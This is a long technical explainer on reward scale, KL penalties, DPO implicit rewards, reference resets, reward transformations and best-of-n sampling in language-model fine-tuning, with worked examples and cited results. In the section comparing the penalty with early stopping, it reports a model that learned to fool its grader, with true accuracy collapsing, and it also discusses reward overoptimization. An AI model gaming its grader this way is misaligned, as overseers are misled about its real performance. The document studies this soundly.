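Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilted policy, and according to the book-summary paper, centring the rewards should help optimization only slightly, if at all. A shift does matter when some rewards come from another source and aren't shifted too. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to continuations without a full stop in the required range. Adding 5 to the reward model's scores but not to this −1 would increase the penalty for a missing full stop by 5.

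The main InstructGPT models were trained with an extra term in the objective that rewarded them for predicting text from the pretraining data. With this term, the tilted policy is no longer the exact optimum in general. Doubling the rewards leaves the optimum unchanged only if β and the weight on the extra term also double.

Language models generate responses one token at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues apply the KL penalty at each token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this setup, in which the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the per-token penalties add up to β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Without discounting, the objective is therefore the same as when the penalty is applied to the whole response at once.

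### Choosing β by looking at the divergence

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For the story continuations, they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary. Each update raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. This amounts to a KL bound, so the scale of the reward doesn't affect the exact optimum.

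The book-summary project did something similar by hand, choosing β in what its researchers call an ad hoc way to reach a range of divergences that seemed reasonable. If the reward model's scores had been twice as large, the chosen β would presumably have been twice as large too. A β published as a fixed setting may therefore have been chosen by a procedure that corrects for reward scale.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked how close training came to the tilted policy. They used a known reward, a classifier's log-odds that a text was positive, and estimated the tilted policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(R/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy still earned clearly less reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Longer training closed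 most of the gap.

### A reward gap measures how consistently judges agree

A reward model trained on comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap between two scores estimates the log-odds that a judge prefers one response to the other, not how much better the preferred response is.

Suppose 95% of judges prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one. The reward gap is log 19, or about 2.9. Now suppose two answers to a medical question recommend different doses, one of them dangerous. Only 55% of judges prefer the safe answer, because most can't tell which dose is dangerous, so the reward gap is about 0.2. With β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies the odds in favour of correct spelling by 19 and the odds in favour of the safe dose by only 1.2.

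The unit of reward also depends on how noisy the judges are. If they are half as noisy, every difference in reward between responses doubles, so at a fixed β the fine-tuned model moves further from its reference even though the responses are no better or worse.

If judges prefer one response to another with odds o, the tilted policy multiplies the reference odds by o to the power 1/β, which is o⁵⁰ with InstructGPT's β of 0.02. This multiplies the reference odds by 7 for a response that 51% of judges prefer, and by about 5 × 10²¹ for one that 73% prefer. The exact optimum would therefore be close to plain reward maximization. InstructGPT's training probably fell far short of that optimum, since it used 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, or only about eight responses per prompt.

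When judges never disagree, their preferences leave the scale of the learned reward almost undetermined. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on these labels. If a reward model orders every training pair correctly, scaling up its scores always improves its fit, so the size of the scores depends on details such as how long the model trains. Gao and colleagues corrected the scale afterwards with labels that reflected the gold model's confidence.

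They thought the wrong scale probably hadn't affected their reinforcement learning, because their optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradient. This reasoning holds without a KL penalty, as in most of their experiments. With a penalty at a fixed β, larger scores would also change the balance between reward and penalty, which Adam doesn't correct.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

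The tilted policy has the same form as a posterior from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to one. The reference policy serves as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood. Fan calls the tilted policy a Gibbs posterior, which is the result of a Bayesian update that uses a score instead of an ordinary likelihood.

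In the three-response example, suppose we draw responses from the reference model and keep every C, 37% of the Bs (1/e) and 14% of the As (1/e²). The responses we keep follow the tilted policy exactly. So the target of KL-penalized fine-tuning is the reference model's output distribution, conditioned on passing a filter that keeps higher-reward responses with higher probability.

On the Bayesian view, the penalty is part of what the developer wants. Without it, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response and lose its variety, even if the reward were perfect. This view also separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of algorithm. A developer could aim at the same target with reinforcement learning, with a filter, or by fine-tuning on samples weighted by exp(R/β). Fan adds that practical algorithms only approximate the target.

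Alignment researchers disagree about whether the reference policy should have this role. One argument against it is that if the reward captures what we want, there is no reason to sometimes give a response worse than the best one. If we want ten different answers to a question, we can reward their diversity directly, and keeping the policy close to web text is an odd way to get it. On this view, the penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and some other limit on how fast the policy changes might work as well.

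The defenders reply that we may never have a reward we can fully trust, so staying close to human text protects against its errors. They also argue that the original distribution has value in itself for models meant to predict or represent what people write. This was partly true of the 2019 story continuations, where Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reward model alone didn't describe the task.

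Neither side's argument determines β. Since exp(2R) is exp(R) squared, doubling the rewards has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. If the judges' odds are the right likelihood, β should be 1, and a β of 0.02 counts their evidence fifty times. A Bayesian would need another reason to treat exp(R/0.02) as the strength of the evidence.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers train in rounds and make the current model the new reference at the start of each one. If every round reaches its optimum, the first gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(R/β), the second multiplies this by exp(R/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to

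π_ref(y|x) exp(kR(x, y)/β).

This is the tilted policy for the original reference with β/k in place of β. In the three-response example, one round gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A second round gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as doubling the rewards did. With more rounds, the policy approaches plain maximization, and the scale of the reward affects only how many rounds this takes.

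In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in practice. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and judged the results with a separate gold reward model that had also labeled the training comparisons. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. Another used β = 0.06 throughout, which should match five rounds at 0.3.

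Around the point where the two runs should have agreed, their scores from the learned reward model were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. No fixed β that the researchers tried matched this result, and lowering β on a schedule that mimicked the resets, while keeping the original reference, closed only part of the gap.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
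| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The percentages are how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets made little difference for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and worsened results for the third.

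This is consistent with the algebra, which is about exact optima. Training stops short of them, and two runs with the same optimum can pass through policies that earn the same learned reward in different ways. Ackermann and colleagues think resets lead to flatter regions, where small changes to the network's parameters barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. In their runs, the reward model's errors did fall as the gradient shrank within a round. The mixed AlpacaFarm results suggest the benefit of resets depends on the task.

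### The penalty compared with early stopping

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with a range of values of β. As the penalty weakened and the policy moved further from the reference, human judges liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the judges' preferences.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. In their experiments, the penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, but did not change the gold score. They set the penalty to zero in the rest of their experiments, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings.

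The algebra of resets suggests why early stopping might act like a KL penalty. Suppose each update resets the reference to the current policy, then maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of weight b towards that reference. After k updates, the policy is the same as if it had been trained to the optimum with the original reference and a penalty of weight β = b/k. Doubling the rewards halves the number of updates needed to reach the same policy.

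Later experiments found more benefit from the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues compared AlpacaFarm runs with and without a penalty, stopping each run early at the point with the best win rate in training. With the penalty, the three sizes of Qwen 2.5 won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of comparisons against reference responses, and without it they won 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2%. The difference was larger when a small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the grader, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%.

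These experiments show that early stopping can't always replace the penalty. They used different models and a different training algorithm from the 2022 experiments, so the earlier result may still hold in its own setting.

Ackermann and colleagues got even better results on both tasks by replacing the KL term with a penalty on the squared norm of the gradient of expected reward. Doubling the rewards doubles this gradient and so quadruples the penalty, which makes the regularization stronger relative to the reward. Under a KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the opposite effect.

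## Direct preference optimization and the reward read off a model

The formula for the tilted policy gives the policy for a given reward function, and it can be rearranged to recover a reward function from a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the rearranged formula to fine-tune language models on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, usually called DPO, also suggests a way to read a reward off any fine-tuned model whose reference model is available.

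### Training on preferences without a reward model

For a reward R and its tilted policy π*, the rearranged formula is

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts a judge's choice from the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*,

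r̂(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

DPO substitutes the network being trained for π* and adjusts it to maximize the probability of the judges' recorded choices. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)). A reward model trained on comparisons uses the same loss, with its own scores in place of r̂. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

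The earlier prompt has responses A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Judges choose C over A 88% of the time, and B over A 73% of the time. With β = 1 and unlimited data, DPO fits these choices only if C is e² × 0.4 = 2.96 times as probable as A, and B is e × 0.6 = 1.63 times as probable as A. The only probabilities with these ratios are 0.18 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.53 for C, which are the tilted policy's probabilities.

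In one experiment, the true reward was a classifier's score for how positive a film review was, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure both reward and KL divergence. DPO earned more reward than reinforcement learning with PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same optimum, so PPO must not have reached it. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%.

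### One reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a per-prompt shift. They prove that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices by judges (Lemma 1) and have the same tilted policy (Lemma 2).

The converse of Lemma 2 holds if the reference gives every response some probability, as shown earlier. The converse of Lemma 1 also holds, because reward functions that predict the same choices assign the same reward differences between responses to each prompt. So the part of the reward that comparisons leave undetermined is exactly the part that doesn't affect the tilted policy, which is why DPO can skip the reward model without losing necessary information.

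By Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, each equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x), a per-prompt shift, from any reward R in the class gives this reward. Each class contains only one reward of this form. If β log(π′/π_ref) equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a shift f(x), then π′ equals π times exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to one over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

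In the example, this picks out the rewards −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Starting from 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0, 1 and 2 gives the same three numbers. Every implicit reward satisfies

Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = 1,

which means that β log Z(x) is zero, so each prompt has a soft value of zero. Economists who study dynamic choice fix the level of payoffs by setting one action's payoff to zero in each state. DPO fixes it by setting the value of the whole state to zero.

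### No common zero and no fixed unit

Suppose the responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the responses to another have rewards of 10, 11 and 12. If the reference probabilities match, both sets of responses have the same implicit rewards, so we can't tell from the implicit rewards that the second prompt has better responses. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reliable reward models are, therefore drops Z(x) only when comparing responses to the same prompt.

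Because the implicit reward is missing the true reward's level, training curves can be misleading. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals −β times the KL divergence of the reference from the trained policy, so it starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy changes. In the three-response example it falls to −0.33, although the true rewards haven't changed. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to explain why the probability of the chosen responses often drops during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses typical of the reference, so their average implicit reward has to fall. In a summarization run with this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Without it, the chosen responses' implicit rewards stayed above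 zero.

If DPO fits the judges' choices exactly, a gap in implicit reward equals the judges' log-odds whatever β is, because a smaller β makes the policy move proportionally further from the reference. But someone who has only the policy and the reference can't recover the reward's scale without being told β, because a policy that is optimal for reward gaps of 1 with β = 1 is also optimal for gaps of 0.1 with β = 0.1. The 2023 paper used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, leaves β out of the implicit reward, which doesn't change how responses rank.

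Training data rarely determine the unit either, because most datasets have only one label per pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite size. The scale of those rewards then depends on when training stops, as it does for a reward model trained on labels from judges who never disagree.

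An error in the reference distorts the recovered reward more than an error in β. When the reference is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* sets its probability to 1 for every response, so the reward becomes β log π. This adds β log π_ref(y|x) to the implicit reward, and because the added term varies between responses, it isn't a per-prompt shift. With reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 for responses A, B and C, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the tilted policy's probabilities were 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. Reading the reward from these probabilities alone would rank A first and C last, the reverse of the true order.

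### From responses to tokens

So far the action has been a complete response, but it can also be the next token, with the prompt and the preceding tokens as the state. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the KL penalty is the same in both descriptions when there is no discounting.

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper applies the soft Bellman equation to this token-level problem. If s′ is the state after token a, then

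β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus potential shaping, with the soft value V as the potential. Summing over a response cancels the intermediate values. V is zero at the end and β log Z(x) at the prompt, so the total is R(x, y) − β log Z(x), as before. The per-prompt shift is the shaping term left over from the start of the response. The 2024 paper therefore widens the equivalence class to include any such shaping over partial responses, and proves that each of these larger classes also has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref).

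Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" and then gives a good or a bad reason, and treat each part as one token. The reference chooses evenly at both steps, and β = 1. The reward model scores only complete answers:

| Answer | Score | Implicit reward of yes or no | Implicit reward of the reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, good reason | 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| yes, bad reason | 0 | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 |
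| no, either reason | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |

Each total is the score minus 1.24. "Yes" has a positive implicit reward because it can lead to the best answer, although the reward model assigns no reward to the word itself. An equivalent reward function could put the whole score on the last token. The implicit reward is one of many ways to divide a response's score among its tokens, and comparisons of complete responses can't show that judges would divide it that way.

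The division may still be useful. In the 2024 paper, the researchers inserted a false salary and a false job title into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The token-level implicit rewards picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This was a qualitative test on a few summaries, and the researchers called for a larger one. The practical attraction, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes it, is that developers get a reward for each step of a solution while labelling only whole solutions. The division isn't very stable, though. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during training. The ranking of tokens by size gradually approached its final form, but the overlap between the top 20% at different stages remained limited.

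### When a reply changes the next prompt

A per-prompt shift is harmless if the model's responses don't affect which prompts it receives. In a conversation they do affect them, because the user's next message depends on the model's last response.

Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the model can either answer at once or ask what the user means. Judges look only at this first reply, and give a reward of 1 for answering and 0 for asking. The user writes again, and the model can give a good reply with reward 1 or a poor one with reward 0. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both options equal probability on each turn, the second turn has a value of log(½e + ½) = 0.62 whether the model first answered or asked. The best policy answers at once 73% of the time.

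Now suppose that replies after a clarifying question are worth 4 and 3, because the model knows what the user wants. This is a per-prompt shift of 3 on one of the two follow-up prompts. Judges who compare two replies to the same prompt still choose the better one 73% of the time, and the best second-turn policy is unchanged. But the best policy for the whole conversation now answers at once only 12% of the time on the first turn. A model trained with DPO on comparisons within each turn would answer at once 73% of the time with or without the shift, because the training data are the same.

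A shift of 3 on the later prompt would be harmless only if the reward for asking also fell by 3, which would be potential shaping over the conversation. If users respond unpredictably, the change in the reward for a reply has to offset the average shift over their possible responses. Whether two reward functions are equivalent then depends on how users behave, which varies between groups.

Judges could compare whole conversations instead. The token-level theorem covers this case if both conversations start from the same prompt and each action has only one possible result, as when an agent calls a calculator. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to conversations and to agents that browse the web, where replies from users and tools can vary. This randomness adds a term that doesn't cancel when two conversations are compared. For the exact optimum, the implicit reward of a conversation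 is its total reward minus V at the start, plus E[V(s′)] − V(s′) for each reply from a user or tool. The extra term measures how much worse than average each reply was.

Suppose an agent can run only one search and report the result in only one way. Half the time the search finds a useful page and the report is worth 4. Otherwise it is worth 0. Judges prefer the useful report with odds of 55 to 1. The agent made the same choices in both cases, so its implicit reward is zero for both, which implies even odds. A reward model could score the useful report higher. If the agent had any freedom in its wording, DPO would change the probabilities of its wording to fit a preference that came from chance differences in what the search found.

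*AgentRM* (2025) applies the implicit reward to agents differently. It samples 16 complete attempts at each task, trains the log-ratio to match the progress score the environment gives each one, and then uses the log-ratio of each action as the reward for that step. The log-ratio therefore has to match the scores' absolute values as well as the differences between them. If no score is negative and some are positive, an implicit reward can't match them on every possible attempt, because exp(r̂/β) must average to 1 over attempts sampled from the reference model.

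### Preferred responses that stay improbable

DPO's loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the preference-tuned models they tested gave the chosen response the higher probability less than 60% of the time on common datasets.

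They also calculated how well the exact optimum would do, using a dataset that records how many raters preferred each response. Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the chosen response the higher probability in 42% of pairs, or 54% after adjusting for length. The exact optimum would score 99% and 98% respectively (medians over a range of β values). Across four models, the actual results were 19 to 59 percentage points below the ideal ones.

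Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When the Pythia model's loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. If the rejected response is eᶜ times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model, correcting the ranking requires a gap in implicit reward of βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.13. A log-probability difference of 20 is plausible for long responses, since each token adds to it.

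Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure the probability of responses under the policy, not their implicit reward. They chose probability because users receive samples from the policy. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, C has the highest implicit reward even though it remains the least probable response.

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that DPO is equivalent to KL-penalized reinforcement learning only if the optimal policy gives every preferred response the higher probability. That condition is unnecessary, because β log Z(x) cancels regardless of which response is more probable. In that example, both methods arrive at 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the fit is exact. Their analysis does show that a model can reduce its DPO loss and still give rejected responses the higher probability, and that the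 gradient weakens as the ranking gets closer to being corrected. Their remedy adds a constraint that favours the preferred response, so its target policy differs from the tilted one.

### Implicit and explicit reward models compared

The theorem guarantees that the implicit form can represent every equivalence class, but not that training on a finite dataset will find the right one. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and ordinary (explicit) reward models on the same preference data. On new examples from the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and by 3 percentage points on average. A small Gemma model also did better after two further rounds of DPO when the labels came from the explicit model, with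 a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% when they came from the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in their paper *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's specific tokens. In a controlled test, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses and used new prompts, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only 1.9% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

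Their explanation is clearest for one-token responses when the internal representations stay fixed. Training then adjusts only the output weights of tokens that appear in the training pairs. Two tokens that don't appear still have an implicit reward gap of zero, so the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance. With longer responses, raising the probability of one wording can also lower the probability of another wording with the same meaning, which could explain accuracy below 50%.

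They then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | new examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | new examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
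| Mathematics | another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. It did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, and the researchers do not explain why.

Some researchers had suspected that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct route. This is possible because a model can give correct responses an implicit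 reward δ higher than incorrect ones without raising their probability by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a response that starts with a probability of one in a trillion can remain very unlikely.

A low score on a benchmark can also reflect different training data. On *RMGAP*, which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of the same size, ranked 70.0% correctly. Unlike the experiments by Lin, Razin and their colleagues, this comparison didn't hold the data and starting model fixed.

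### Moving the reward to another model

If the log-ratio contains a reward, it should be possible to give that reward to a model with a different reference. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, did this with a small model and a larger one. They treated the small model's β log(π/π_ref) as the reward for the larger model, with a KL penalty of weight λ towards the larger model's own reference. The best policy is then proportional to

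π_ref,large(y|x) × (π_small(y|x)/π_ref,small(y|x))^(β/λ).

Only the ratio β/λ matters, so a developer can use the method without knowing the β used to train the small model. The developer still has to choose the ratio, which determines how strongly the method applies the small model's changes. Zhu and colleagues set it to 10 in a dialogue experiment.

Transferring the small model's implicit reward to a larger model gives a different result from copying the small model's behaviour. Suppose the small model has reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and final probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the larger model's reference is uniform. With β/λ = 1, the larger model's best policy under the transferred reward is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which is also its tilted policy for the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The larger model's implicit rewards are then −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. The gaps between them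 are the same as for the small model, but each reward is 0.28 lower because the zero of an implicit reward depends on the reference.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues trained the larger model to match the small model's log-ratios, multiplied by β/λ, on a set of existing responses. Their loss has no term for the change in the reward's zero point, so in general a policy can't match the log-ratios on every possible response. The method still raised the win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. In a test where the reward depended only on the length of a summary, it did about as well as training the larger model directly with PPO.

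Proxy tuning instead skips training and multiplies the larger model's probability for each token by the small model's ratio for that token. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper interprets this as transferring the implicit reward. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) similarly connects implicit rewards to contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens by comparing two models' probabilities.

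Token-by-token transfer is only approximate because each token's implicit reward includes the value of the small model's likely continuations. In the yes/no example, the tuned small model outputs "yes" 61% of the time. Suppose the larger model's reference also gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, but follows "yes" with a good reason 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the small model. A "yes" is then more likely to lead to a high score, so the larger model's tilted policy for the same scores outputs "yes" 71% of the time. Proxy tuning gives only 61%, because it multiplies the larger reference's even odds by the small model's ratios.

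## Transformations that keep only the ranking of responses

A *monotone transformation* replaces each reward R with g(R), where g is an increasing function. It preserves the ranking of responses but can change the gaps between rewards. This makes no difference to an agent that picks responses directly and maximizes reward alone, but under a KL penalty it can change which response is most likely.

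If a prompt's responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, the tilted policy with β = 1 gives them probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Raising B's reward from 1 to 1.9 keeps the ranking the same but changes these probabilities to 0.13, 0.50 and 0.37. B is now the most likely response because C's reward advantage of 0.1 is too small to outweigh B's higher reference probability.

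The ranking alone barely constrains the tilted policy. A response's probability divided by its reference probability is exp(R/β)/Z, which increases with the reward. Conversely, any policy for which this ratio increases with rank is the tilted policy for the reward β log(π/π_ref), which ranks the responses the same way. The ranking of A, B and C is therefore compatible with both a policy close to the reference and one that almost always gives C.

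Noisy comparisons reveal the reward gaps between responses, so they can distinguish the two reward functions. But a developer can't determine from these comparisons whether average log-odds is the right thing to maximize.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the outputs a developer wants. A response y to a prompt x is good with probability p(good|x, y), and one reasonable goal is to sample from the reference model's distribution conditioned on the response being good. By Bayes' rule, this conditional distribution is proportional to π_ref(y|x) p(good|x, y). Raising p(good|x, y) to the power 1/β lets the developer adjust how strongly the model favours good responses, and gives the tilted policy for the reward log p(good|x, y).

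A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't estimate the probability that a single response is good. Wang and colleagues therefore count a response as good if a judge would prefer it to some benchmark response to the same prompt. If the benchmark scores b(x), the Bradley–Terry model gives this a probability of σ(R(x, y) − b(x)), so the reward to maximize is

u(x, y) = log σ(R(x, y) − b(x)).

Well below the benchmark, u rises by about 1 for each extra point of R. Well above it, u levels off just below zero.

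Suppose one response beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their log-odds of winning are 4.6 and 6.9, so with β = 1 the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10. The transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that if the benchmark is already good, people would see little difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure that difference reliably.

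Comparisons leave a per-prompt shift in the reward undetermined, so they don't determine where the benchmark lies on the reward model's scale. The shift doesn't affect the policy if the raw reward is used, but it can change the policy if a nonlinear function of the reward is used. In the three-response example, a benchmark score of 1 gives the responses probabilities of 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34 under the tilted policy. If the reward model had added 5 to every score for this prompt and the benchmark had stayed at 1, all three responses would count as good and the policy would be almost exactly the reference. If it had subtracted 5 instead, the probabilities would be 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, as with the raw rewards. Scoring an actual benchmark response with the same reward model makes the shift cancel, but the developer still has to decide which response is good enough to serve as the benchmark.

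The transformation also requires scores in units of log-odds, so scores rescaled to a variance of 1, like those Ziegler and colleagues used, would no longer give the right probabilities. Changing β can't correct a wrong unit. In the example, doubling R − b(x) gives 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46, whereas halving β gives 0.17, 0.34 and 0.49.

The log-sigmoid suits a developer who wants responses that clear a certain standard, but a developer who cares how far they exceed it would want a different function. Like a raw reward gap, p(good|x, y) still measures only how consistently judges agree.

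### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's dialogue datasets, which contain 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters for each, then used PPO to fine-tune a small PaLM 2 model with a range of β values. For harmlessness, the benchmark was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained a model to predict the 85th percentile of their scores.

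The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence, whether measured with a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. No people judged the outputs, and the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones. At similar divergences, the transformed reward led to fewer responses with very low or very high scores. It also reduced how often responses were formatted as lists or told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, both of which the raw rewards encouraged.

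Neither half of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the benchmark score without applying the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as expected for a per-prompt shift. Applying the log-sigmoid with a benchmark of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using raw rewards.

The transformation also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the benchmarks for helpfulness and harmlessness 90% of the time each, while another beats one benchmark 99% of the time and the other 45% of the time. Each response's raw log-odds add up to 4.4, so the two responses tie. Adding log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, this product is the probability that it is good in both respects. In the experiments,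 the sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw ones. It also did better when Wang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and instead drew up to 191 responses and returned the one with the highest combined score.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives an even more extreme transformation. It finds which reward, limited to a fixed range, leads a KL-penalized model to earn the highest average user reward. This reward is the maximum for every response whose user reward is above a threshold and zero for every response below it. The threshold equals the average user reward that the resulting policy earns.

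With a maximum reward of 2, the best reward for A, B and C is 0, 0 and 2. This two-level reward raises the average of the original reward from 1.35 to 1.43, but also raises the KL divergence from 0.32 to 0.47. Multiplying the original rewards by 1.25 gives about the same divergence and a higher average, 1.49. The two-level reward is therefore best when the developer limits the range of rewards, but not when the developer limits the divergence.

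### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 2 in the example, the result is A only if both draws are A, which has a probability of 0.25. Both draws are A or B with probability 0.64, so the result is B with probability 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 and C with probability 0.36. These probabilities depend only on the reference probabilities and the ranking, so they are the same for rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1.9, 2.

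If there are many possible responses and no ties, a response's probability under best-of-n is

n π_ref(y|x) u(x, y)ⁿ⁻¹,

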